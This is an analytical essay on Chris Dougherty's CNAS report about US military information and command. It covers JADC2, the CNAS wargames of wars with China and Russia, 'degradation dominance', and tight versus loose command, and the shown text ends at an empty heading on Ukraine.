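# Chris Dougherty's "More Than Half the Battle": information and command in warfare

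## Background: networked warfare, JADC2 and the report's main claim

*More Than Half the Battle*, by Chris Dougherty, is a report on how the US armed forces gather information and command their troops, and how a war with China or Russia would affect both. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it in May 2021. Commanders have always had to learn where their own forces and the enemy's are, decide what to do, and get the decision to the people who must act on it. Since the 1990s, US forces have done this largely through satellites, radio data links and computer networks, mostly against opponents who could not disrupt these systems, as China and Russia can. Dougherty argues that the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) has responded by trying to rebuild a lead in information that it cannot get back. He wants it instead to learn to fight well on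 damaged networks while damaging the enemy's.

Before joining CNAS, Dougherty was senior adviser to the Pentagon official in charge of strategy and force development. He led the writing of major sections of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which sets the Pentagon's priorities. He also prepared the wargames and analysis that fed into it, according to *Chris Dougherty*, a conference biography from C4ISRNET. Part of the report is therefore a complaint about what became of a strategy he helped write. His role gives him authority on what the strategy meant. He claims less authority on Chinese and Russian military thought, noting that he is not a specialist on either country, reads neither Mandarin nor Russian, and worked from translations and secondary sources.

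The full strategy is secret, but the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) outlines it. Competition between states had replaced terrorism as the main concern. Rivals now contested land, air, sea, space and cyberspace, where US forces had once gone and operated as they wanted. Some rivals were also working out how best to target US "battle networks", the linked sensors, command posts and weapons through which US forces fight.

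Dougherty also helped put "information advantage" into the strategy's force-planning construct, the list of missions that the armed forces must be able to carry out together. In *Confronting Chaos*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks, Dougherty (2021) explained that his team meant a temporary and contested edge in using information, whether through technical systems, better thinking or influence on what others perceive. They chose "advantage" because "superiority" and "dominance" suggest a lead that lasts. The strategy never defined the term in public, and its public summary still calls for the armed forces to "gain and maintain information superiority". Dougherty complains that, without a definition, the Pentagon went on building technology for the old goal of superiority.

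### How US forces came to depend on networks

Information dominance, the old goal, is a lasting and lopsided lead in gathering and using information. Its model is the Gulf War of 1991. US forces had begun to digitise in the 1970s, and their quick victory over Iraq persuaded many planners that information systems and precision-guided weapons had won the war. Digitisation sped up after that victory, and again after the attacks of September 2001.

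A few precision weapons can replace many unguided bombs, but only if somebody knows exactly where the target is. Dougherty's extreme example is the drone strike on a single suspected terrorist, in which weeks of surveillance and terabytes of data go into firing one missile. The weapons need information in flight too. The Global Positioning System (GPS), a set of navigation satellites, helps steer Tomahawk cruise missiles and guided bombs to their targets. Headquarters also use GPS to track their own units, and combine those positions with intelligence about the enemy into a "common operational picture", a shared map of friendly and enemy forces.

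The United States relies on satellites to carry orders and data because it fights far from home with widely scattered forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022), a briefing for the US Congress, describes a communications network that the Pentagon had tuned to operations in the Middle East. The network's older satellites sit about 35,800 kilometres above the earth, which delays every signal, and they were not designed to work well under electronic attack. In the most common attack, a transmitter on the ground beams radio noise at the satellite, which then cannot pick out the signals of its legitimate users. This jamming does no physical damage and its effect ends when the transmitter stops, so an attacker can try it with less fear of starting a wider war.

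During the Cold War, engineers had to assume that the Soviet Union would attack US communications. After the Soviet collapse, the Pentagon planned for wars with states such as Iraq and North Korea, which could not threaten US systems in space, in cyberspace or across the radio spectrum, and it designed its systems for those wars. As US forces moved more tasks onto the network, they became more effective against weak enemies, but a strong enemy had more to gain from breaking it. Dougherty regards US dominance in the 1991 Gulf War as a passing accident, the product of US investment, "a perfect opponent, and luck".

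China and Russia studied that war too. They arrived at a method Dougherty calls "information degradation and command disruption" (ID/CD), which means attacking the networks early, before the shooting starts if possible, to disrupt the decisions that depend on them. He discussed it a year before the report with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, in CNAS's *Virtual Panel Discussion on Emerging Concepts in Joint Command and Control* (2020). Dougherty said, "They want to knock out our eyes and ears," and Work said that China's whole theory of victory was to break US battle networks apart.

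The two men differed on how well placed the United States was to respond. Work pointed out that its services had practised joint command, in which one commander directs forces from several services, since 1986. He thought this experience would let them move faster than China, though he was not yet confident that they would prevail. Dougherty doubted that the practice had been joint at all. He said the services were good at "adjacent" command, meaning that they fought next to each other and, outside a few communities such as special operations, truly combined only at very high levels of command. If he is right, the US advantage in experience is smaller than it looks, and an enemy who cuts the links to those high headquarters also cuts the services off from one another.

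### JADC2 and "every sensor to every shooter"

Command and control is how commanders decide what forces should do, pass on the orders and direct their execution. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes the authority to give an order from the technical means of sending the order and the information behind it. Military writers often include the technical side in a longer term, C4ISR, which stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

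By 2018 the US military's networks and planning methods were poorly suited to a fast war. Each service had developed its own tactical network, and an Army network could not exchange data with a Navy or Air Force one. Joint doctrine had commanders planning air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead, but Pentagon officials expected that future wars might give commanders only hours, minutes or even seconds to decide. Their answer was Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, a plan to connect the sensors of all the services in a single network. Artificial intelligence software would search the combined data for targets and recommend the best weapon for each, whether a missile, a jammer or a cyberattack.

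Officials liked to compare it to Uber, whose software matches a passenger with a suitable nearby driver without either of them searching. In JADC2 the target takes the passenger's place and the weapon the driver's. (The comparison has an obvious weak point. Uber runs on mobile-phone and Wi-Fi networks that nobody is trying to jam.)

The slogan for all this was to link "every sensor to every shooter". In one Air Force demonstration, an Army howitzer shot down a target standing in for a cruise missile. A howitzer is an artillery gun normally used against targets on the ground. It has no radar to find a missile in flight, but it can join in air defence if a network sends it tracking data from sensors elsewhere. If every radar, satellite, ship, aircraft and gun in a theatre were linked this way, a commander could in principle answer any threat with the best-placed weapon.

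JADC2 was a concept, with no single programme or budget line behind it, and outsiders could only guess at the cost. One analyst put the directly related programmes at about $1.2 billion for the 2022 financial year; the data firm Govini, counting far more generously, arrived at $22.5 billion since 2017. The work itself sat with the services:

- The Air Force had the Advanced Battle Management System. It began as a replacement for the E-8 JSTARS, an aircraft whose radar tracks vehicles on the ground, and in 2019 the service turned it into a plan for a digital network. The howitzer test was part of it.
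- The Army had Project Convergence, a series of experiments. The 2020 round involved about 750 people at three bases and ended with live demonstrations in the Arizona desert.
- The Navy started Project Overmatch in October 2020 to link its ships with Army and Air Force equipment, and the Marine Corps shared in it.

Dougherty accepted that US forces badly needed new networks, but he objected to a design that depended on constant long-range connections that China or Russia would certainly attack.

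### The main claim

Dougherty calls the wider contest a "techno-cognitive confrontation" between the two sides' information systems and between the human decisions that depend on them. He holds that the United States will not dominate this contest again, because China and Russia are too capable to allow it and because a war between great powers would be so fast and destructive that neither side could keep a clear picture for long. He therefore wants the Pentagon to aim for "degradation dominance", in which both sides lose information but the United States suffers less from the loss. US forces would show that they can operate well enough with damaged systems and do proportionate damage to the opponent's, until Chinese and Russian leaders lose confidence that a first blow against US networks would bring a quick win. The name is a little unfortunate because it keeps the word "dominance", which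 Dougherty wants the Pentagon to give up.

Dougherty's precedent is night fighting. Japanese sailors in the Second World War, North Korean and Chinese troops in Korea, and the Vietcong all used darkness to escape superior US firepower. After Vietnam, the Pentagon decided to "own the night". It bought night-vision equipment, rewrote its doctrine and trained hard, and by the Gulf War US forces preferred to attack in the dark. An enemy then had to choose between fighting by day, exposed to US firepower, and fighting at night, when he was probably even worse off. Dougherty wants to confront China and Russia with a similar choice. They could attack US networks, risking a larger war and retaliation against their own networks, only to create conditions in which US forces are comfortable fighting. Or they could hold back and leave the US networks working.

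The night-vision analogy explains the dilemma better than it explains how to create one. Night-vision equipment let US soldiers see when their enemies could not, but no device does the same for a force whose satellites are jammed. Dougherty proposes more robust networks, though most of the advantage would have to come from people who can act sensibly on little information. He thinks the United States has a natural lead here. Chinese and Russian leaders keep tight central control of their forces and script the opening of a war in advance, so confusion ought to hurt them more, while US doctrine favors mission command, in which a superior states the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it.

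This argument has two difficulties, and Dougherty concedes the facts behind both. China and Russia would be fighting close to home, with buried cables to fall back on, while US forces would depend on exposed radio and satellite links. US commanders have also not followed their own doctrine. At the CNAS panel, Dougherty remarked that, after twenty years of combat, many people would say the forces had not practised what they preached. The Pentagon would therefore have to train its forces to gain a lead in coping with confusion, and that lead would have to be large enough to outweigh the advantage China and Russia would have from fighting close to home.

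Dougherty's programme has four lines of effort, which he drew from wargames and computer modelling:

1. Make an attack on US information systems risk a wider war, for instance by spreading satellite ground stations across more countries and sharing important systems with allies.
2. Resist Chinese and Russian information operations in peacetime, mainly by supporting allies who have dealt with them for longer.
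3. Achieve degradation dominance in space, in cyberspace and across the radio spectrum, through "loose" methods of command that survive broken links and through credible means of striking back at the enemy's systems.
4. Organise and train for damaged networks, with permanent units that mix the services and exercises in which communications fail.

Only part of this is about equipment, so Dougherty writes of "information and command" rather than C4ISR. He had set out to develop new ideas for C4ISR, but concluded that better systems were necessary but not enough. He argues that the functions in that label have little in common except the network that joins them, so a discussion that starts from it tends to end in "widgets" and neglect training, organisation and how people decide. He uses "information" to include propaganda and deception as well as surveillance. He uses "command" as the military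 historian Martin van Creveld does, to cover everything involved in directing forces, including communications. At the CNAS panel, he had illustrated why better systems are not enough with an example in which one officer has the better picture of the battle and another has the missile. A network can carry the first officer's request to fire, but two people who have never met or trained together are unlikely to trust each other with their weapons.

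## The wargames behind the report

Dougherty and his colleagues at CNAS ran more than ten wargames over about eighteen months, most of them about a war over Taiwan or the Baltic states around 2030. In a wargame, players make the decisions for each side and umpires work out the results. In these games, a "red team" played China or Russia, a "blue team" played the United States and its allies, and nobody used classified information. The COVID-19 pandemic forced the games online, which helped the organisers control what each team knew and whom it could talk to. A dead radio link, for example, is hard to imitate when players share a room. The results also fed into a computer simulation of the Baltic war.

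### How the red teams fought

Dougherty thinks China and Russia would want to keep any war with the United States small and close to home, partly because a total war could turn nuclear. A local war would also matter more to them than to Americans, draw in fewer US allies, and let them fight under the cover of their own air defences and anti-ship missiles. He compares their likely plan to "bite and hold", a French and British tactic of the First World War in which troops seized a limited piece of ground and massed artillery stopped the German counterattack. A modern attacker would need time to seize its objective before US forces arrived in strength, and would use ID/CD, the early attack on US networks and command, to gain that time.

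Most red teams opened in much the same way. They jammed US satellite links from the ground, and fairly often they also hacked or bombed the ground stations. They used cyberattacks to disrupt GPS as a whole, though no team physically attacked a GPS satellite. They also used false signals ("spoofing") to mislead particular weapons that steer by GPS, sometimes only to make a guided bomb miss its target and sometimes to send it into a hospital or school for propaganda. They used lasers and jammers to blind US surveillance satellites over wide areas.

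Red teams also cut undersea cables, usually where the cables come ashore. Chinese teams often took Taiwan, Japan, Guam and Hawaii off the cable network, leaving them with satellite links that carried less and were easier to jam. Russian teams had less success in the Atlantic because many cables connect Europe and North America, and Russia's few special-purpose submarines could not cut them quickly enough.

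Some of the most useful targets were dull. US Transportation Command moves troops and supplies, and many of its networks are unclassified and open to contractors with poor security. Red teams broke in to look for the US deployment timetable. They also broke into air operations centres, the headquarters that direct air campaigns, to steal the shared map of the battle and the daily list of missions.

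Once fighting began, Russian teams moved quickly from jamming particular frequencies to flooding broad stretches of the radio spectrum. This disrupted their own radios too, but they expected it to hurt US forces more. The approach is nearly Dougherty's idea of degradation dominance with the sides reversed. No team silenced US forces completely, because nobody can jam every frequency all the time, but the jamming split them into small groups, mostly from a single service. These groups could communicate only within line-of-sight radio range and fought with whatever weapons and sensors they had.

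Other attacks tried to change what people believed. One Chinese team put out fake videos in which Taiwan's president and its top general surrendered. It also faked footage of several waves of Chinese troops ashore, when only one wave was there, struggling to hold a narrow beach. The team hoped Taiwan would send its few reserves to the wrong place.

Russian teams used "reflexive control", the Russian concept of prompting an opponent to respond in a way that is predictable and harms him. They stirred up unrest in Baltic cities with large Russian populations, such as Narva in Estonia. Local security forces and NATO units predictably hurried there, and the main Russian force took part of eastern Latvia almost unopposed. Dougherty retells this as a short story about a US company lured into a Latvian town.

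One team playing China put political prisoners on the first ships it sent across the Taiwan Strait, so that it could film "civilian" deaths when US and Taiwanese missiles hit the ships. The umpires did not fully work out the political effects of such tactics, so the games are good evidence that a clever opponent would think of them, but not that they would split an alliance.

### Central command and the opening script

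Dougherty connects these scripts to how China and Russia run their armed forces. Both have concluded that the best way to coordinate a fast war is to make decisions at the top and automate as much as possible below. Russia reorganised its forces under joint strategic commands in 2010 and opened a national command centre in 2014. China put its new joint theatre commands directly under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping leads. In 2015 it gathered its space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare units into a Strategic Support Force, also under the commission. China dissolved that force in April 2024, but according to The Strategist's *‘Four services and four arms’ lifts CCP control over information warfare* (2024), the commission kept direct control of the information warfare organisations.

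Both countries also doubt their own officers. Xi has complained of "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make decisions, deploy troops or cope with surprises. A script helps with all five, at least for a while. Dougherty compares it to the opening plays an American football coach plans before the game.

Dougherty expects such forces to do badly once events depart from the script, and much of his case for degradation dominance rests on that expectation. The games offer little direct support for it. They covered only the opening days and weeks of a war, when the scripts are meant to apply, and the scripts mostly worked.

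### What happened to the blue teams

CNAS played more than eight games set in the Indo-Pacific, covering campaigns of several days to several weeks. The first surprise was how fast and destructive the fighting was. Losses of ships and aircraft typically exceeded the combined US and Japanese losses at Coral Sea and Midway, two of the most destructive air and naval battles of the Second World War. When their networks let them see and communicate, both sides did catastrophic damage with long-range precision weapons, and without that ability they scrambled to find out what was going on.

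Dougherty also found that a side gained an enormous advantage if it could throw the enemy into confusion while keeping enough order to command its own forces. The red teams won this advantage in nearly every scenario in which the US side fought by its current methods. (A US team also fared badly in the Pentagon's own wargame of October 2020.)

The advantage then compounded. A blue team that had lost its surveillance and communications chose its targets more slowly, and its supply networks broke down, so red kept the initiative. Blue players did find workarounds, such as relaying messages through drones when satellite links failed, but usually too late to change the outcome. This is the report's best argument for training with broken networks in peacetime, since the players could adapt but mostly ran out of time.

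### The escalation dilemma

A red team that wanted a small war had to decide how hard to strike US networks, since a heavy strike might bring in more countries. Teams playing China argued at length over whether to attack Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and other countries that host US forces or information systems. They worried most about Japan, because it has large armed forces and might fully enter the war if attacked.

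Dougherty wants the United States to make this choice harder, and his most striking example comes from a European game. A Russian team attacked the air operations centre at Ramstein, the US air base in Germany. The blue team quickly moved the centre's work to Pope, an airfield in North Carolina. The Russian players could now stop the United States from directing its aircraft over Europe only by striking deep inside the United States. They were frustrated, and wary of what such a strike might set off.

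The blue team had based the move on a real one. In *AFCENT executes command and control of AFCENT from Shaw AFB US*, Vidal described a September 2019 exercise in which staff at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina ran a day of US air operations in the Middle East, normally the job of a centre at Al Udeid in Qatar. Commanders had expected for years that Al Udeid would be a target, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they gradually moved more of its staff to South Carolina. By the time Iranian missiles hit the Qatar centre in 2026, its staff had left and the command was directing the air war from Shaw, according to a summary of the magazine's reporting by the aviation website MiGFlug.

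So the relocation is practical, but whether it deters anyone is unclear, because Iran has no missile that can reach South Carolina and never faced the Russian players' choice.

The move also has a drawback that is less obvious in the Ramstein example. A headquarters in North Carolina can direct aircraft over Europe only while the links across the Atlantic hold, which they probably would for a time because there are so many cables. Dougherty also suggests moving important facilities from Hawaii to the mainland, but Chinese teams in the Pacific games often cut the cables to both Hawaii and Guam. A headquarters on the mainland would be safer from missiles but might have no dependable way to reach its forces. These teams were willing to isolate a US state, so their restraint about American territory seems to have applied more to bombing it than to disrupting it.

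Not every red team hesitated. Russian teams attacked NATO airbases, supply networks and command systems aggressively, hoping to inflict so much damage that the alliance would back down. Dougherty contrasts these attacks with the teams' limited incursion into Latvia. The contrast could mean that the Russian players were caught in the dilemma or, just as plausibly, that they had resolved it by deciding that heavy strikes would keep the war short.

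Red teams in both theatres liked jamming and other attacks that did no permanent damage. Dougherty proposes making those attacks less effective and making it harder for the attacker to tell whether they worked. An attacker who cannot rely on jamming must then either give up, in which case the policy has succeeded, or start the war with missiles.

### Answering in proportion

The dilemma is much weaker if China and Russia can attack US networks while keeping their own working. Both have backup command posts as well as their buried cables. They have also deliberately mixed nuclear and conventional forces in some areas, so that an enemy who attacks one risks appearing to attack the other.

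AirSea Battle, an American concept published in 2010 for fighting China, called for a "blinding campaign" of widespread strikes on Chinese networks, many of them deep in the mainland. Dougherty thinks this made military sense but was never a credible threat, because US political leaders would rightly hesitate to do it early in a war. He proposes that the United States announce in advance that it will respond to any attack on its information and command systems in proportion, though not necessarily in kind. The policy would allow US forces to attack any enemy system involved, regardless of its location or whether it was connected to nuclear forces. China and Russia would then have to choose between leaving US networks alone and exposing their own to attack.

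Dougherty admits that the policy carries three risks. The first is that China and Russia might not believe the threat. To make it credible, he would build the necessary weapons and demonstrate some of them, especially those that do not cause physical destruction. He adds that even a half-believed threat would complicate the enemy's planning. The second risk is that the policy might escalate a war. Dougherty replies that Chinese and Russian planners already assume that US forces will attack their networks, so a clear statement might prevent a miscalculation. The third is that a policy of answering attacks might let the enemy set the scope and pace of the war. He replies that China or Russia would be starting the war anyway, and that the United States would remain free to do more than respond.

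The last reply is sound but limited, and geography weakens the first. If China jammed US communications satellites, jamming Chinese satellites in return would do less harm, because China would be fighting near home and could use its buried cables, which can't be jammed. To do comparable damage, US forces might have to hack the cables' control systems or bomb the command posts the cables serve. The United States would then be answering a temporary attack with a destructive one on the mainland, and Dougherty's objection to the blinding campaign would apply to his own policy.

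Dougherty's reply about escalation addresses only the miscalculation in which China or Russia does not expect the United States to hit back. Systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces create another. If a shared command post goes silent, leaders in Beijing or Moscow have to decide whether the United States is responding to an attack on its satellites or preparing a nuclear first strike. An announced policy would help somewhat by giving them a reason to believe it was the former. But they would have to trust that policy while their own information was failing, and degradation dominance is partly an effort to make them distrust their information.

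Dougherty recognizes this danger when American systems are the target. He warns that attacking the sensors that track objects in space could lead to nuclear war, because they are closely tied to a country's ability to respond to a nuclear first strike. The same reasoning applies to Chinese and Russian systems. A safer version of the policy would exempt systems known to serve nuclear forces, but it would reward China and Russia for mixing those systems with conventional ones. This trade-off is hard to avoid, and the report does not offer a solution.

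### How much the games can prove

Red teams in the wargames were reluctant to destroy satellites, but Dougherty warns that this may reflect "wish-casting and mirror-imaging" by the Americans who played Chinese and Russian planners. They may have held back because they hoped nobody would fill space with debris. He adds that the games did not go beyond the first weeks of a war, after which real commanders might become more aggressive.

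Dougherty raises these doubts only about space, but they also apply to the Ramstein game. The players who were reluctant to strike North Carolina were very likely mostly Americans. Translated writings can only partly correct for this, and Dougherty could not check the players' instincts against the originals. Doctrine also describes what officers plan to do, whereas a political leader would decide whether to bomb the United States.

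The games are better evidence of how players respond to losing their networks than of how likely that loss is. How often jamming succeeded depended on what the organisers and umpires assumed about equipment whose real performance is secret, so the blue teams' network losses partly reflect those assumptions. The players' responses are real observations, although Dougherty reports them as a general pattern and not game by game.

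No red team physically attacked a data centre, which Dougherty called the "dog that didn't bark". He warned that as the Pentagon moved its data and software to the cloud, it should expect missiles, special forces or saboteurs to attack the buildings that housed them.

In the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said two in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and a drone had landed near the third, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). It was the first time military action had disrupted a major US technology company's data centre, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*.

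An Iranian news agency said that Iran had chosen the Bahrain site because such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The motive is plausible because, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, the Pentagon's cloud and its JADC2 networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and taxi apps. He could not establish whether the strikes had affected any US military computing.

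In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). By September the company's Bahrain region was effectively offline. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that Amazon could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, though most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies. A military user could do the same if it had copied its data in advance and still had a link to the other site.

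Dougherty's warning was right, and his red teams missed a kind of target that Iran, a much weaker country than China, attacked almost at once. Iran also hit such targets in two countries that hosted US forces, a step the Chinese teams had agonised over. The comparison with China is loose, since Iran was retaliating for strikes that had killed its supreme leader and had little reason to keep the war small. But a Chinese government that thought it was losing over Taiwan might also see little reason for restraint, and the games ended too early to test this.

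## The May 2021 proposal: command that works when networks fail

Dougherty's ideas about command start from two problems, which he calls paradoxes. The first is about who should make decisions. An operation that combines aircraft, ships, artillery, cyberattacks and satellites needs a lot of coordination, and in the US system the staffs who can provide it mostly work for three- and four-star commanders. But a fast war would leave little time to consult those staffs, and jamming might make it impossible, so the units doing the fighting would need to make more decisions themselves. Dougherty expects this problem to trouble US forces more than their opponents, partly because US forces would be more scattered.

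The second problem is that linking every sensor to every shooter takes long-range connections, which an enemy will attack. The signals also help the enemy find US forces, and anyone who broke into the network might see where those forces were across the whole theatre. In his War on the Rocks essay, Dougherty lowered the goal to connecting "enough sensors to enough shooters".

### Tight and loose operations

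Dougherty wants US forces to be able to switch between two ways of operating. "Tight" operations, the current habit, are centralised, hierarchical and precise. "Loose" operations are delegated and improvised, and accurate enough for the purpose. These are the main contrasts he draws:

| | Tight | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent damage to the network | Keep working on a damaged network |
| Control | From the centre, through the hierarchy | Delegated, between peers |
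| Communications | Follow the chain of command | Mesh networks, set up as needed |
| Sensors | A few very capable ones | Many expendable ones |
| Targeting | Precise | Sufficient |
| Security | Trust the network | Trust the individual user or device |
| Satellites | Large, government-owned, in high orbit | Small, commercial, in low orbit |

Loose operations depend first on mission command. It is already the preferred approach in US doctrine, but satellite links and live video have let distant headquarters interfere in the smallest decisions, a habit officers call the "10,000-mile screwdriver". Dougherty also suggests command by negation, in which subordinates go ahead unless a superior objects, so a jammed force can keep acting without waiting for permission.

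He would then separate command from control and communications. In a tight system, messages follow the chain of command, so an enemy who jams one link can cut a unit off from both its orders and its data. In a loose system, the commander keeps the authority but sends orders over whichever network still works. Control of a task can pass to whoever is in contact, even someone from another service. For example, a fighter pilot who sees a column of tanks could directly ask an Army rocket battalion to fire on it.

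In Dougherty's diagram of the tight system, the pilot's request passes through eight links. It goes up through the squadron, the air operations centre and the air commander to the joint commander, then down through the land commander, a division and a brigade to the battalion. Dougherty gives no reliability figures, but as an illustration, if each link works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the request gets through with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. A direct link would get it through 90 percent of the time. If the pilot can also try a relay through one other aircraft when the direct link fails, the chance rises to about 98 percent.

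Assuming that links fail independently makes the loose system look better than it is, because a jammer that floods a wide band of frequencies may break many links at once. In the extreme case, where all the links work or fail together, every route succeeds 90 percent of the time and the direct request is only faster. The headquarters on the long route also do more than relay messages, since one of them may know that another pilot has asked for the same rockets or that friendly troops have just moved into the target area.

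The services can send requests directly to one another only if their radios can communicate. The Air Force has a few aircraft carrying the Battlefield Airborne Communications Node, which translates between frequencies and signal formats. Dougherty wants to put such translators on tankers, transport aircraft, ships and ground stations, and calls the result a "Rosetta Stone" network. He compares the translators to the dongles that connect a new laptop to an old screen. Data could then pass from one service's equipment to another's, over long distances and around broken links, without a satellite. He would also build many small networks that could each work alone, and store data with the units that need it.

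A mesh network is hard to jam, but its many transmitters can reveal where troops are. Pence (2021), in *Fighting as Intended*, describes how Russian forces at Zelenopillya, Ukraine, in 2014 located a Ukrainian brigade by its radio signals, confirmed the position with drones and destroyed two battalions with rockets within 30 minutes. Dougherty proposes using directional signals and very short bursts, which reduce both the danger and the amount of data a unit can send.

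Dougherty also assumes that China and Russia have already broken into US networks. On a restricted network, anyone who gets in tends to count as trustworthy. He would instead check each user, device and piece of data, as some file-sharing networks do, and keep the ability to undo malicious changes. This would limit the damage an intruder could do, although a captured radio might still pass the checks until somebody noticed it was missing.

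The last part is "good-enough" targeting, for battles that leave no time to locate each target exactly. Blue teams in the CNAS games faced large numbers of low-value targets among decoys and air defences. They used cheap drones and ground sensors to mark out a "kill box", an area that held enemy forces, and covered it with cluster munitions. They expected to waste some weapons, but calculated that the volume of fire would more than make up for it. Dougherty also favours weapons that can search for a vehicle on their own once they reach the right area.

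Dougherty accepts that rules of engagement would have to limit the harm to civilians, but doesn't say how. In his Baltic scenario, the kill boxes would be in Latvia, the country US forces had come to defend. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and some don't explode until a person disturbs them. Red teams also publicised and exaggerated civilian deaths to weaken the alliance, and deaths caused by this method would help them do so.

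### The Group W simulation

Group W, which did the modelling for CNAS, simulated attacks on Russian ground forces in eastern Latvia. It ran the model thousands of times with three architectures. One had tight control and communications, one had loose control and communications, and one mixed tight and loose elements. The loose and mixed architectures found more of the enemy's forces and delivered more weapons against mobile targets. Their detection rates also varied less from run to run.

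The differences look large on the charts because the axes run only from 80 to 94 percent for detection and from 86 to 97 percent for weapons delivered against mobile targets. All three architectures fit inside those ranges, so the average gain from operating loosely must be less than 14 points for detection and less than 11 for delivery. Gains within those limits could still matter a good deal. For example, if the share of weapons that failed to arrive fell from 12 percent to 6, commanders would have half as many failures to compensate for.

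For fixed targets, the axis runs only from 97.5 to 99.5 percent, and Dougherty concludes that the tight system still works well. This makes sense because an airfield will be in the same place tomorrow, so a slow headquarters does the attacker little harm. Players in the wargames made a similar distinction. They were willing to operate loosely against troops in Latvia or ships in the Taiwan Strait, but kept tight control of scarce hypersonic missiles and of strikes on Russian or Chinese territory.

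One result of the simulation is hard to reconcile with the games. Even the tight architecture delivered roughly 86 percent or more of its weapons against mobile targets, whereas blue teams using current methods usually lost the games. The simulated jamming may have been milder, or something other than weapons delivery may have decided the games. Dougherty does not publish the inputs that would help settle this, such as how often links failed, how long each headquarters took to handle a request, and how many aircraft and missiles the Russian defences shot down. The charts also count only weapons delivered, not tanks destroyed or civilians killed.

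### Rēzekne and the night-fighting comparison

Dougherty illustrates the proposal with two short stories set in Rēzekne, a town in eastern Latvia, in 2030. In the first, a US company commander drives out to watch a protest. Her four drones stop responding, then her satellite and other long-range radios go dead. The nearest friendly unit is 50 miles away, and relations with her Latvian allies are frosty. Her soldiers know what to do in an ambush, but she has had no training for losing her drones and communications in a situation like this.

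In the second, she belongs to a permanent squadron that mixes the US services and trains with Latvian troops. Intelligence has warned of a Russian trap, so her company goes in as bait. Six jammers start up. Her drones send short bursts reporting only what has moved, instead of live video, and relay the data to one another until it gets through. Her radio operator can still reach headquarters because the company is "one big mesh net". F-35 fighters and a reaction force are ready to close in on the Russians.

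Because the jamming fails, the second story is mainly an argument for resilient links, good intelligence and allies who trust each other. The company never has to fight without its network. It comes closest when the platoons spread out through the town and take up their positions without a word, because they have practised together for two years. A story in which the mesh failed too and the commander still succeeded would be a harder test of Dougherty's ideas.

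His comparison with night fighting has the same problem. The mesh network in Rēzekne, like night-vision goggles, removes much of the handicap, so neither really shows forces learning to fight blind. Darkness also comes at a known hour and covers both armies, whereas a jammer's operator chooses the time, place and frequencies, and can spare the links his own side needs.

Dougherty mentions what may be a better precedent only in a note. In August 1942, the US Navy lost several ships and more than 1,000 sailors to a Japanese night attack at Savo Island, the battle Pence uses to warn against overconfidence. The Navy gradually became better at night fighting during the Second World War by improving how it gathered information and commanded its ships. Its recovery supports Dougherty's view that organisation matters as much as equipment, but also suggests that learning this during a war can mean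 heavy losses. Such a lead may not last either, as one of his sources on night vision suggests by including "Rise And Fall" in its title.

### How much to delegate

Mission command comes from *Auftragstaktik*, a Prussian and German tradition that many US officers equate with delegating as much as possible. *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe, 2020) argues that they have misread the history. Before crossing the river Meuse at Sedan in May 1940, German armoured divisions rehearsed at length and issued detailed orders. One division then pushed ahead and took ground on its own initiative, which left it exposed, with no tanks across the river. Central coordination saved it when the corps commander, Heinz Guderian, rushed tanks over and narrowly beat a French counterattack to a vital ridge.

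Lythgoe's other main case is Israel. In 1956 its brigades fought almost independently, failed to support one another and often hit their own side. Israel then tightened control and did far better in 1967. The comparison is imperfect because in 1967 Israel also began by destroying most of Egypt's air force on the ground.

Dougherty's most useful argument against relying on mission command is that shared understanding fades. Commanders and subordinates agree on a picture of the battle beforehand, but the battle departs from it, and units that cannot communicate gradually stop working to the same plan. Lythgoe proposes a repeating cycle in which the commander coordinates, communicates the aim, lets subordinates act, gathers their reports and coordinates again. This works well enough for loosely coordinated operations if units can communicate occasionally. Because the cycle depends on that contact,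 initiative can replace a network only for a while, and Dougherty does not estimate how long.

Some tasks are hard to delegate. In *Mission Command in a Multi-Domain Littoral Environment*, Miller borrows the idea from organisational economics that units with more freedom adapt better to local surprises but coordinate worse with each other. If a cyberattack blinds an enemy's air defences for a few minutes, for example, aircraft, artillery and ground troops must act together to use the gap. Much like Dougherty, Miller concludes that armies should train in both centralised and delegated command and switch between them as needed.

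But a unit that has lost contact cannot receive an order to switch, so someone has to decide beforehand which decisions pass to it and when. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, complained that the doctrine starts with a bias towards delegation and gives officers no tools for working out where control should lie. Dougherty's proposal has the same gap. He says the choice should depend on "missions and conditions", which is true but would give a captain in Rēzekne little help.

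Pence would instead equip some units without satellite links, radio networks or computer systems, and train them from the start to use field telephones, buried wire and motorcycle couriers. These units would go in first, while enemy jamming was at its worst, and destroy the jammers before better-connected forces followed. He argues that a headquarters used to digital systems needs time to change its habits when they fail, and the enemy can attack during that time. CNAS's blue teams had this problem and found their workarounds too late.

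Pence's scheme is a stricter test of fighting without networks than anything in Dougherty's stories, but it suits only part of the force. A courier can reach a battalion a few miles away, but he can't reach a pilot in flight and would have to travel by boat to reach units across the Pacific. Pence also admits that US divisions and corps lack the scouting units that would have to replace drones and satellites. His units make most sense as a backup in case the mesh networks prove less robust than their designers hope.

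### Evidence from Ukraine

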